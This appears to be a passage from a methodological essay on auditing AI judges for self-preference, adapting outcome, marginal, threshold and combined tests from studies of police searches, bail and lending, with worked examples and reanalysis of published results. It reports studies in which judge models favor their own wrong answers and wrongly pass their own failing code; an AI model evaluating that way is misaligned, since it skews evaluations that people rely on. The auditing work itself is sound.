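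The two rates therefore can't always come from the same verdicts. The researchers may have kept ties when they calculated the legitimate share but forced the judge to choose when they calculated the harmful rate. If so, some of the cases behind the 86% were ties, and Qwen favored itself less strongly than the figure suggests. An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the full table of counts for each opponent, including ties.

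Despite these problems, some of the study's practical advice is sound. Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well a model performs a task before using it to judge that task, and concentrating human review where the model is known to struggle. They also found lower harmful rates when judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

### Newer judges

All eleven judges date from 2024 or earlier, and today's leading models are far more capable. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) applies the same distinction between harmless and harmful votes to somewhat newer judges, including two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3. Roytburg and colleagues reran the math, MMLU and programming experiments with a set of models that also included DeepSeek-V3, and added controls for mistakes unrelated to authorship.

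In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which covers models from 2026, removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the judges' self-preference. The study has no answer key, so it can't show how often the judges were right when they picked their own outputs.

Repeating the experiment on current models would require harder questions. If a model answers 99% of 500 problems correctly, its rival answers 97% correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the model will be wrong and the rival right in only about five pairs. A single vote would then change the harmful rate by 20 percentage points. If each model instead solved 70% of the problems, about 480 problems would produce 100 such pairs.

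## Why success and error rates mislead when opponents differ in strength

Becker's argument for the outcome test applies to marginal cases, those right at the threshold. Auditors usually average over every case above it, so a group with more clear cases will have a higher average even when both groups face the same threshold. This problem, called inframarginality, affects AI judges whenever their opponents differ in strength.

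### One search rule, two hit rates

Simoiu and colleagues explain the problem with an example about police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying drugs or weapons, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell the high-risk drivers from the low-risk ones. The officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, whatever their race. They therefore search only the high-risk drivers, and they find drugs or weapons in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers.

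Nobody wants to be searched, so in this setting a low success rate is the sign of unfair treatment. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that the officers in this example don't treat anybody differently because of race. The outcome test would still suggest that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

The test would also give the same result if the officers did discriminate. Suppose they searched Black drivers whose risk was at least 5%, but white drivers only if their risk was at least 60%. They would still search the same people, because no driver's risk falls in the range the change affects.

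The tests can also mislead when drivers' risk varies continuously instead of falling into two types. Simoiu and colleagues describe two imaginary police forces with identical statistics. Both search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" ones, and both find something in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. The benchmark test and the outcome test therefore both suggest that red drivers face a lower threshold. In the first force they do, at 30% compared with 35% for blue drivers. In the second force, the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue ones, so both tests give the wrong answer. The second force finds it easier to tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones, so it can search fewer innocent blue drivers. This lowers its search rate for blue drivers and raises the share of those searches that find something.

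In general, the success rate is the average of R, the decision-maker's estimate of the chance of success, over all cases where R is at or above the threshold t. Lowering t reduces this average by adding weaker cases. But the average also depends on how R is distributed above t, which has nothing to do with fairness.

### The same judge against three opponents

Here is a version for AI judges, with invented numbers and our own arithmetic. A judge compares its own answers with those of three opponents, in 100 deciding pairs each. As before, R is the judge's estimate of the chance that its own answer is correct, and we assume R is accurate. The match with the even opponent comes from the earlier outcome test example.

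| Opponent | R, and the number of pairs with that R | Pairs in which the judge's own answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 in 80 pairs, 0.60 in 15, 0.20 in 5 | 86 |
| Even | 0.90 in 30 pairs, 0.60 in 20, 0.40 in 20, 0.10 in 30 | 50 |
| Strong | 0.80 in 5 pairs, 0.40 in 15, 0.05 in 80 | 14 |

A fair judge picks its own answer when R is at least 0.5. A lenient judge does so from 0.35.

Against the weak opponent, the fair judge picks its own answer in 95 pairs and is right in 76 + 9 = 85 of them (89%). It picks the opponent's answer in the other 5 and is right in 4 (80%). Its own answer is wrong in 14 pairs, and it picks that answer in 10 of them, so its harmful self-preference rate is 71%. The other results are calculated the same way.

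| Judge | Opponent | Right when it picks itself | Right when it picks the opponent | Harmful self-preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Weak | 89% | 80% | 71% |
| Fair | Even | 78% | 78% | 22% |
| Fair | Strong | 80% | 89% | 1% |
| Lenient | Weak | 89% | 80% | 71% |
| Lenient | Even | 67% | 90% | 46% |
| Lenient | Strong | 50% | 95% | 12% |

The fair judge uses the same threshold against both opponents, but the outcome test gives a different result for each. Against the weak opponent, its votes for itself succeed more often than its votes for the opponent, so it looks too hard on itself. Against the strong opponent, they succeed less often, so it looks biased in its own favor. Both gaps come from clear cases. The judge's votes for itself against the weak opponent succeed so often because 80 of the 95 were clear.

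The harmful self-preference rate is even more misleading. The fair judge's rate of 71% against the weak opponent is well above the lenient judge's 46% against the evenly matched one. If an auditor had tested each judge against only one opponent, the fair judge could easily have looked worse.

The two judges have identical results against the weak opponent because no pair in that match has an R between 0.35 and 0.5. Even many more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. The judges disagree on 20 pairs against the even opponent and 15 against the strong one, so those matches can be used to tell them apart.

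Combining all three matches would also work in this example. The fair judge would be right 85% of the time whichever answer it picked, while the lenient judge would be right in 77% of its votes for itself and 93% of its votes for opponents. But this works only because the weak opponent is as far below the judge in strength as the strong opponent is above it. Without the strong opponent, the fair judge is right in 86% of its votes for itself and 78% of its votes for opponents, so it again looks too hard on itself. The best model on a leaderboard has the same problem, because it has no stronger opponents to balance the weaker ones.

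### Why looking only at wrong answers doesn't help

The harmful self-preference rate also has this problem, even though it covers only pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong, because some wrong answers are much harder to recognize than others. Against the weak opponent, 10 of the judge's 14 wrong answers are in pairs where it had good reason to rate its answer as likely to be right. Against the strong opponent, 76 of 86 are in pairs where it gave its answer only a 5% chance of being right.

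The link to the opponent's strength is easier to see in a formula. Let a be the share of deciding pairs in which the judge's own answer is correct, which statisticians would call the base rate. Let s be the share in which it picks itself, and L the share of those picks that are right. Then

harmful self-preference rate = s × (1 − L) / (1 − a).

Against the weak opponent, the rate is 0.95 × 0.105 / 0.14, or 71%. As opponents get weaker, a rises, which shrinks the denominator, and the judge picks itself more often, which raises s. The rate therefore goes up unless L rises enough to compensate.

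The same problem arose in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of committing another crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Its developers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both races. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains why a single threshold tends to produce unequal error rates when base rates differ. In Broward County, police rearrested about 21% of Black defendants for violent offenses, compared with 12% of white defendants. A group with a higher base rate has more members above any given threshold, including more who would not have reoffended. The paper also cites a proof by Chouldechova that when base rates differ, an imperfect predictor can't have both equal error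 rates and equally reliable predictions.

A high error rate isn't good evidence of a double standard, though it can do harm whatever its cause, and base rates can themselves reflect past injustice. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) compares the situation to a teacher who grades two sections of a class with the same rubric. If more students in one section deserve a B, a larger share of the students in that section who don't deserve one will get it by mistake.

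Forcing error rates to be equal can make decisions worse. For example, making the fair judge reject its own answer in the 15 pairs where R is 0.60 would lower its harmful self-preference rate against the weak opponent from 71% to 29%. But the judge would then be right in 86 of the 100 pairs instead of 89.

The effect is strongest for a judge that relies only on the two models' records, like the one described earlier. With a threshold of 0.5, its harmful self-preference rate would be 100% against the weak opponent and 0% against the strong one.

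Suppose a judge recognizes the correct answer 80% of the time, whoever wrote it, and ignores which model is stronger. Its harmful self-preference rate is 20% against every opponent, but its votes for itself would be right 96% of the time against the weak opponent and only 39% of the time against the strong one. This judge overestimates its chances against strong opponents because it ignores how good they are, even though it doesn't favor itself.

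### Do stronger models favor their own mistakes more?

Chen and colleagues found that stronger models tended to have higher harmful self-preference rates, especially on math and MMLU, and interpreted this as overconfidence. But all eleven judges faced the same seven opponents, so the stronger judges had a larger advantage over most of them, which could produce the same trend even if the judges were fair.

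Suppose a strong judge faces six opponents that are weak compared with it and one that is its equal. If the judge is fair and the numbers are as in our table, its average harmful self-preference rate is 64%. Of the same seven opponents, a middling judge might find two weak, three even and two strong. If it is also fair, its average is 30%. An auditor comparing these averages would conclude that the stronger judge is about twice as biased.

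The results for individual opponents show how much the opponent matters. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU.

| Opponent | Harmful self-preference rate | Right when it picks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 92.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Phi-3.5 | 88.9% | 93.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 70.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.2% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.7% | 45.0% |

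The judge and the questions are the same in every row, but the harmful self-preference rate ranges from 21% to 100%. A fixed preference for its own answers would not explain such a large range unless the opponents' strength also mattered. The pattern is not unique to this judge, since on both math and MMLU, ten of the eleven judges had a higher rate against the tiny Llama-3.2-1B than against GPT-4o.

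Even a fair judge could do badly against Llama-3.2-1B. When a model with one billion parameters answers a multiple-choice question correctly and a model with 72 billion gets it wrong, the small model may have guessed, and its explanation may be poor. A judge that reads both answers would then have good reason to pick the wrong one. Gemma-2-2B is also small but is the exception in the table, so size is only a rough guide to how convincing an opponent's answers are.

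We can also keep the opponent fixed and vary the size of the judge. Here are the harmful self-preference rates of the five Qwen judges on MMLU.

| Opponent | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 47.3% | 55.2% | 70.0% | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 13.5% | 31.3% | 27.2% | 20.7% |

The rate rises steadily with the judge's size against Phi-3.5, but not against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent. If larger models simply favored their own mistakes more, we would expect it to rise against both. Opponent strength fits the pattern better, although some of these figures come from few pairs.

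Other studies give reason to doubt that self-preference simply grows with strength. On HealthBench, where a ratio of 1 means no self-preference, Pombal and colleagues measured 1.54 for GPT-5 but only 0.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude was on the panel that supplied the ground truth, which may have hidden some of its bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that even models whose answers rarely ranked first favored themselves.

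### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Fair judges could produce the trend, but that doesn't show these judges were fair. One way to check is to measure how often a judge is right when it picks its own output. If R is accurate and the threshold is 0.5, that rate can't be below 50% in the long run, however strong the opponent is, because it is an average of numbers that are all at least 0.5.

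Against GPT-4o, ten of the eleven judges failed this check on MMLU. When they picked their own answers, they were right less than half the time, from 0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 45% for Qwen2.5-72B. Only Llama-3.3-70B passed, at 69%. Nine judges failed on code and five on math. The large Llama and Qwen models all passed comfortably on math, so this check shows no sign that they favored their own answers too much there.

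The individual figures are imprecise. Qwen2.5-72B picked itself over GPT-4o on only 43 of the 1,000 MMLU questions, and some of those weren't deciding pairs, so a judge with a true share above 50% could easily score 45% by chance. It is much less likely that ten of eleven judges would fall below 50% by chance, even allowing for the shared questions.

These judges were therefore probably not both accurate and fair, at least on MMLU and code. But that doesn't show they held their own answers to a lower standard. Chen and colleagues didn't tell the judges which model they were up against, and a judge that treats GPT-4o like an average opponent will overestimate its own chances. That can't be the full explanation, since a judge that completely ignored its opponents' strength would have about the same harmful self-preference rate against all of them. The judges may have adjusted too little for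 strength, repeated their own mistakes, or favored themselves, and we can't tell which from the success rates.

A more direct approach is to keep the question and the opponent the same and replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer (a stand-in). The opponent's strength then can't explain a difference in how the judge votes. Roytburg and colleagues did this with vote probabilities. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU.

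| Opponent | Vote probability for its own wrong answer | Vote probability for stand-in answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.6% | 87.4% | 12.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 19.2% | 11.7 points |

The judge was 69 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer against Llama than against GPT-4o. But it was also 68 points more likely to vote for the stand-ins, so authorship explains almost none of the difference between the opponents. The judge still favored its own answers by about 12 points against each opponent. The Llama figure may be too low, because the vote probability was already close to 100% and could hardly go higher.

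The remaining favoritism also grows with the size of the judge, which suggests that opponent strength doesn't explain the whole trend. On MMLU, the average difference between a judge's own wrong answers and the stand-ins was 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen model, then 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points as size increased. The difference also rose with size among the Llama and Gemma judges. The largest Qwen model had only 50 wrong answers to test, and these may have differed from the stand-ins in ways other than authorship. Still, I think opponent strength accounts for much of the high harmful self-preference rates in strong models, but probably not all.

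The published results lack some of the most useful numbers: for each judge and opponent, how many deciding pairs there were, how many of them the judge's own answer won on the merits, and how often the judge was right when it picked the opponent. With these, auditors could compare judges that had a similar advantage over their opponents. Chen and colleagues could also have reported vote probabilities, because they took each verdict from the scores the model gave to three possible labels. The probabilities would help identify the close pairs, where a lenient judge and a fair one behave differently.

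### When a judge is 20 times as likely to pass its own failures

The same problem affects judges that pass or fail one output at a time. Pombal and colleagues asked twelve models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model.

That sounds like extreme favoritism, but a fair judge could produce a similar number. Suppose a judge predicts whether code will pass each test and approves only the tests it expects the code to pass. Whoever wrote the code, it passes 98% of the tests the judge approves and 10% of the rest. Now consider 1,000 tests of a strong model's code and 1,000 of a weak model's.

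| | Strong model's code | Weak model's code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it looks likely to pass | 950 | 500 |
| Failures among these, which the judge wrongly approves | 19 | 10 |
| Tests it looks likely to fail | 50 | 500 |
| Failures among these, which the judge catches | 45 | 450 |
| Share of all failures that the judge wrongly approves | 30% | 2% |

The judge is about 14 times as likely to approve a failure from the strong model as one from the weak model. The strong model makes few obvious mistakes, so a large share of its failures are subtle. If the judge is itself the strong model, this will look like self-preference, even though the judge applied the same standard to both models.

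GPT-5's ratio of 20 is therefore weak evidence of favoritism on its own, but the other results make it unlikely that base rates explain everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another strong coding model, judged the tests almost as accurately as GPT-5 did (95% versus 97%), but its ratio was only 1.8. Pombal and colleagues also compared models of similar ability and found that self-preference shrank in some cases but did not disappear.

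## Testing the cases on which the judge is undecided

Success rates and error rates mislead because they mix close cases with clear ones. The most direct fix is to look only at the close cases, which show where the decision-maker's threshold lies. An auditor who can't identify the close cases can estimate the threshold with a statistical model, or allege bias only when the benchmark test and the outcome test agree. These methods come from studies of courts, police and lenders. Looking at close cases suits AI judges especially well because their vote probabilities can show how close a case was.

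### Borderline defendants

Court records don't show which defendants a bail judge nearly detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang got around this in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* by using data from Miami and Philadelphia, where courts assign bail judges to cases almost at random.

Their method relies on some bail judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 white defendants and a lenient one releases 70. Because chance decided who got which judge, the two judges' defendants should be about equally risky. If police rearrest 12 of the 60 defendants the strict judge released and 17 of the 70 the lenient judge released, the ten extra releases led to five extra rearrests. Those ten defendants are the marginal cases, and their rearrest rate is 50%. If the same calculation gives 30% for Black defendants, the bail judges are accepting more risk from white defendants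 than from Black ones.

The subtraction works only if the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus ten more. If the two rank defendants differently, the result mixes marginal cases with others. Hull notes that this assumption is especially hard to defend in New York City, where bail judges seem to differ a lot in how well they predict misconduct.

In the 2017 version of the Miami and Philadelphia study, release raised the chance of rearrest by 24.6 percentage points for marginal white defendants and by only 4.9 points for marginal Black defendants. A comparison that didn't isolate marginal cases suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang attribute the gap mainly to false stereotypes, partly because it was much smaller among experienced bail judges.

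### What a gap at the margin proves

Hull proves two propositions about such gaps. The first is that if a decision-maker predicts accurately but has different thresholds for two groups, the average outcomes of the groups' marginal cases must differ. Marginal cases are those whose predicted chance equals the threshold, and accurate predictions come true at the predicted rate. If the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment from northerners and 90% from southerners, its marginal northerners repay 80% of the time and its marginal southerners 90%.

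The other proposition is that if outcomes differ at the margin, accurate prediction combined with a single threshold can't explain the decisions. The cause may be a taste or a false belief, but the difference in outcomes doesn't show which.

Cases away from the margin can sometimes narrow this down. If predictions are accurate, then within each group, the cases a decision-maker ranks higher must turn out better on average. Suppose a judge's own answers are right 45% of the time when it is undecided, but only 40% of the time when it leans toward them. Accurate predictions could not produce those votes under any choice of thresholds, so the judge has biased beliefs in Hull's sense.

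But equal outcomes at the margin don't guarantee equal treatment. Hull cites a study of Texas traffic stops in which troopers effectively searched similar drivers at random, but searched minority drivers more often. The marginal test didn't detect this, because searching more drivers at random doesn't change how likely each one is to carry contraband. The test would also miss an AI judge that ignored both answers and voted for itself 70% of the time.

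Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, raise a more basic objection. Even if we knew the outcomes of marginal cases, they might not reveal bias toward a group, because the threshold can also depend on other things. Suppose a bail judge accepts a 50% risk from defendants who would lose a job in jail and a 30% risk from everyone else, whatever their race. If the marginal white defendants mostly have jobs and the marginal Black defendants mostly don't, their outcomes will differ although race has no effect on the threshold. A threshold that depends on employment can also hide a real racial bias or make it appear to run in the opposite direction. This can happen even if employment is equally common in both groups, because the marginal defendants may still differ.

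Canay and colleagues prove that the test works if the threshold depends only on the group and on traits the auditor controls for. They think this condition is hard to meet in bail decisions, because a judge may care about a defendant's family or misjudge the risk posed by people with certain kinds of criminal record.

Much of the disagreement with Hull is about what "bias" means. For Hull, the bail judge's legal task is to limit misconduct, so a judge who changes the threshold for employed defendants has departed from that task, and the gap correctly shows this. He also notes that the same decisions can fit many descriptions. For example, the bail judge who forgets to ask useful questions may have a single threshold given what she knows, but her threshold would seem to vary from defendant to defendant if we compared her with someone who had asked them. Canay and colleagues object that a similar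 definition of bias can classify a judge as biased even when her threshold ignores race entirely.

The same dispute could arise with AI judges over answer length. Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer whenever it has at least a 40% chance of being correct, no matter who wrote it. Suppose also that the judge's own answer is the longer one in 80% of close pairs. Its own answers will be right in 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44% of those pairs. This judge is biased by Hull's definition, because its task was to find the correct answer, but Canay and colleagues would not call it biased toward itself. Either way, the judge's model gets undeserved wins, and hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent them.

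### Finding an AI judge's close pairs

An auditor of an AI judge can identify marginal cases without random assignment, because a vote probability near one half means the judge's estimate R must be near its threshold. The auditor collects the deciding pairs among these cases and counts how often the judge's own answer is the correct one. For an unbiased judge, this should happen half the time. If the rate is only 40%, the judge is voting for itself on weaker evidence than it requires for the rival.

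This doesn't require the vote probability to equal R. A judge can exaggerate its confidence on clear pairs, as long as a split vote means it is undecided. We also need only one number rather than a comparison of two groups, because exactly one answer in each deciding pair is correct. If the judge's own answers are right in 40% of close pairs, the rivals' are right in the other 60%.

In the example with three opponents, no pair falls exactly on a threshold, so we look instead at the weakest cases in which each judge still picks itself. For the lenient judge, these are the pairs with R = 0.40. It is right in 8 of 20 against the even opponent and 6 of 15 against the strong one, or 40% in both matches. The fair judge's weakest votes for itself come at R = 0.60 against the weak and even opponents, where it is right 60% of the time, and at R = 0.80 against the strong one. The fair judge's harmful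 self-preference rate of 71% against the weak opponent doesn't affect this test. The test still can't distinguish the two judges against the weak opponent, because their verdicts there are the same.

Counting separately for each opponent is useful because a judge can also fail by ignoring how good its opponents are. When such a judge finds two answers equally convincing, the only remaining evidence is the models' records, which it doesn't use. Its own answer would therefore be right in 86% of close pairs against the weak opponent, 50% against the evenly matched one and 14% against the strong one. A lenient judge's own answer would instead be right in less than 50% of close pairs against every opponent that supplied enough of them.

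Random label errors are also less of a problem here than they are for the harmful self-preference rate. If 10% of an auditor's labels are wrong, a fair judge's answers will still appear right in half of the close pairs, because the errors go equally in both directions. A true rate of 40% would appear as 42%, so label errors make favoritism slightly harder to detect but don't make a fair judge look biased.

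The main drawback is that this test needs many close pairs. With 100 close pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a true rate of 40% is only just distinguishable from 50%. With 400, it is about 5 points. If the judge is confident about nearly everything, finding that many close pairs would mean running it on thousands of pairs.

### Using every pair in a regression

A regression can make the estimate more precise by using the less close pairs too. The simplest version is

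log-odds that the judge's own answer is correct = a + b × (log-odds of its vote for itself).

Log-odds are the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability, so they are zero when the probability is one half. When the vote is evenly split, the last term is therefore zero, and only a determines how often the judge's answer is right. If a is 0, the answer is right 50% of the time, and if a is about −0.41, it is right 40% of the time. The slope b should be positive, since answers the judge favors more strongly should be right more often.

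This checks calibration by author, that is, whether the same vote probability is equally trustworthy for the judge's answers and for its rivals'. If a is −0.41 and b is 1, then among answers with a vote probability of 80%, the judge's own will be right 73% of the time and its rivals' 86%. Hull shows that for an algorithm that chooses by applying a cutoff to a score, the marginal outcome test is the same as comparing calibration at the cutoff.

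The regression gains its extra precision by assuming a linear relationship between the log-odds. If the true relationship is curved, clear pairs can distort the estimate at one half, bringing back some of the problem the marginal test was meant to solve. The auditor should check the regression against a direct count of the close pairs.

Adding the difference in length between the two answers makes *a* describe close pairs of equal length, so a preference for long answers no longer counts toward it. This helps find the cause of the favoritism, but the auditor should also report the version without length, because undeserved wins are a problem whatever causes them.

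### Getting a usable vote probability

Judges are often much more confident than they should be. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested models on a related task, deciding which of two passages was more relevant to a search. In about 75% of the pairs where swapping the order of the passages changed a model's pick, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. Neither run on its own would have revealed that the model was undecided. One of the models, Gemma, had an average confidence of 0.979 when it was right and 0.963 when it was wrong.

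Combining the results from the two orders helps, but the method matters. Suppose a judge votes for its own answer with probability 0.99 when that answer comes first and 0.04 when it comes second. The plain average is 0.515, which looks like a close case. However, the judge favors its own answer more strongly when it comes first (0.99) than it favors the rival's answer when that comes first (0.96). Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.67, so the judge leans toward its own answer. This method assumes that coming first adds the same amount to the log-odds of either answer, which an auditor can test on pairs of answers from other models.

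When a judge reasons before giving a verdict, the auditor has to repeat the whole judgment many times and count the votes. A single run isn't enough because the reasoning has usually decided the vote before the judge writes it, so the probability of the final word is close to 0 or 1 even if another run would have ended differently. Turning off the reasoning would take less compute, but it would create a different judge. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases, while Qwen models seemed to favor themselves more when they reasoned first.

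Using too few runs can also put the wrong pairs in the sample. Suppose a judge is undecided on 50 pairs and votes for itself 80% of the time on another 400. An auditor runs each pair ten times and keeps those with four to six votes for the judge. On average, this selects about 33 of the undecided pairs and 48 of the others, so most of the selected pairs are not close. Since the judge leans toward itself on the wrongly selected pairs, its answers will probably be right more often there, which can hide favoritism. Running the selected pairs again and judging them only on the new votes would identify most of the mistakes.

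No published study appears to have run a marginal outcome test on an AI judge's preference for its own answers. The closest is *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which treats several kinds of bias as calibration errors. Its main judge, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, stated its confidence that people would prefer the first of two answers. The researchers grouped the pairs by whether either answer came from the judge's model family, by which answer was longer and by presentation order. Within each group, they compared different levels of the judge's confidence with how often people preferred the first answer.

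They then trained a correction on human labels. It reduced the calibration errors by a median of about 46% for model family, 60% for length and 64% for order. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average across five datasets. All of that gain must have come from pairs that the correction moved across 50%, since only those verdicts changed.

These results are encouraging for the regression approach, but they don't measure self-preference. The study groups a judge's own answers with those of related models, and its error measure ignores direction, so a judge that underrates this group could get the same score as one that overrates it. The study also uses human preferences as the standard, and raters can favor answers for their length or style.

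### Neighbors in a ranked list

Some judges rank many answers at once, as in the medical study where each model ranked eight. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) adapts Becker's idea to this format. If a ranking is unbiased, swapping adjacent answers based on their groups should not systematically improve it.

For an AI judge, the auditor would collect the rankings in which the judge's own answer is directly above a rival's. If the rivals' answers in those pairs have better grades on average, the judge is ranking its own answers too high. The auditor would also check the pairs in which the rival's answer is directly above the judge's. Comparing adjacent answers is enough, because if every answer is at least as good on average as the one below it, the same is true of answers further apart.

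Roth and colleagues tried the test on a LinkedIn algorithm that decides whom to notify about a job. When a woman ranked directly above a man, the man tended to have the better outcome. The researchers also examined the algorithm's scores, which confirmed that it underestimated men relative to women.

Comparing neighbors in a ranking only approximates a test of marginal cases, because neighbors aren't necessarily tied. If the judge's answer is clearly better than the next one, a small amount of favoritism won't show up. This problem shrinks as lists get longer, since neighbors then tend to be closer in quality, but it could still be considerable with eight answers.

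### Estimating thresholds from a model

When auditors can't see which cases were close, they can try to infer the threshold from totals. Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test for police searches, where the data record only how often officers search each group and how often they find something. The test assumes that every stop follows three steps.

1. The officer estimates the driver's chance of carrying contraband. These chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose average and spread depend on the driver's race and the police department.
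2. The officer searches the driver if the chance is at or above a threshold, which also depends on race and department.
3. If there is a search, the officer finds contraband with exactly the estimated chance.

A computer then looks for the distributions and thresholds that best reproduce the real search and success rates. For a single group in a single department, this is impossible without further assumptions, because there are three unknowns (average, spread and threshold) but only two observed rates. Four races and 100 departments would give 1,200 unknowns and 800 rates. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that race and department each make a separate contribution to the average and the spread, which leaves 606 unknowns.

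They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The success rates for white and Black drivers are only three points apart, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice as high as for Black drivers. Searches of Asian drivers succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, which suggests substantial discrimination under the outcome test, but the estimated thresholds for these two groups are nearly the same.

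In Raleigh, the outcome test seems to have been wrong about which drivers faced discrimination. Officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of their searches of Black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers. The higher success rate for Black drivers would suggest discrimination against white drivers. But the threshold test estimated a lower search threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%). According to the model, more of the Black drivers were obvious cases, which raised the success rate despite the lower threshold. Stops of Black drivers were also three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search after an officer reported seeing suspected contraband, which gives this explanation some independent support.

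The results held up when the researchers let thresholds vary randomly between stops or analyzed different years and age groups separately. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the test correctly found little difference between days. But they couldn't check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when searching Black and Hispanic drivers, which might justify a lower threshold.

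The assumed curves are a bigger concern. The two imaginary police forces described earlier had identical search and success rates but opposite patterns of discrimination, so those rates alone can't identify the thresholds. The model's estimates of the thresholds depend partly on the shape assumed for the curves. A close fit to the observed rates is therefore weak evidence that the thresholds are right, and Gaebler and Goel criticize the method for being sensitive to the exact form of the model.

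To use the threshold test on an AI judge, an auditor could replace departments with opponents and race with authorship. Unlike a researcher studying police searches, the auditor could grade both answers and so also learn how often the judge's own answer was correct across all deciding pairs. Each match would then have three observed numbers for its three unknowns, so the auditor wouldn't need to assume that different matches resemble each other.

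The shape assumption may be less plausible for judges than for police, though. Suppose a model is slightly better than its rival at most questions but clearly worse at arithmetic, because the rival can run code. Its values of R would form one cluster just above 0.5 and another near 0, and no beta curve has that shape. The test also assumes that R is accurate. If a judge repeats its own mistakes, its false confidence will appear in the test as a low threshold. I would use the threshold test only when vote probabilities are unavailable, such as when a company publishes its judge's verdicts but not the judge model.

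### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler fix that doesn't require a particular curve. Their combined test finds discrimination against a group only if the decision-maker both chooses members of that group less often and has more success with the members it chooses. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

They prove that a positive result is correct if four conditions hold. The decision-maker must estimate each person's chance of success accurately and apply a threshold to each group, and both groups must have members at every level of chance. The last condition, monotonicity, requires the share of people who belong to a given group to rise or fall steadily as the chance of success increases. One group is then stronger throughout the range, which rules out cases where one group has more of both the very good and the very bad members.

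To prove this, suppose the bank doesn't discriminate against southerners, meaning that its threshold for them is no higher than its threshold for northerners. We can show that the two tests won't both suggest discrimination against southerners. If southerners are the stronger group overall, the bank will approve them at least as often as northerners, so the benchmark test won't suggest it. If northerners are stronger, monotonicity ensures that they remain stronger on average among people above any given threshold. Approved northerners will then repay at least as often as approved southerners, so the outcome test won't suggest it. At least one test is therefore always right, although we don't know which when they disagree.

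Gaebler and Goel found that monotonicity held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, criminal risk scores and police stops. In simulations based on those data, positive results from the combined test were almost always correct, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the favored group. They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest.

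The theorem also covers decision-makers whose choices are partly random, provided they are about equally sensitive to quality in both groups. This helps with AI judges, whose verdicts can change from run to run.

Under the combined test for pairwise judging, a judge favors itself if it picks itself in more than half of the deciding pairs and is right less often when it picks itself than when it picks the rival. Here are the results for the example with three opponents.

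| Judge | Opponent | How often it picks itself | Success rate of votes for itself, compared with votes for the opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Weak | 95% | 9 points higher | Inconclusive |
| Fair | Even | 50% | Equal | Inconclusive |
| Fair | Strong | 5% | 9 points lower | Inconclusive |
| Lenient | Weak | 95% | 9 points higher | Inconclusive |
| Lenient | Even | 70% | 23 points lower | Favors itself |
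| Lenient | Strong | 20% | 45 points lower | Inconclusive |

The combined test never flags the fair judge, but it flags the lenient one only against the even opponent. Against the strong opponent, the lenient judge's votes for itself are far less successful than its other votes, but it votes for itself too rarely to meet the test's other requirement. A model much weaker than its rivals could therefore favor itself considerably without being detected. The example is only an illustration, because R takes just a few values in each match and the theorem requires answers at every level.

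Real data can be inconclusive for the opposite reason. In the Chatbot Arena comparisons described earlier, GPT-4 picked its own answer 90% of the time. We calculate that people agreed with 92% of its votes for itself but only 52% of its votes for the other model. The benchmark test suggests favoritism and the outcome test doesn't, as we would expect when a strong model faces mostly weaker ones. No published study appears to have applied either the combined test or the threshold test to AI judges.

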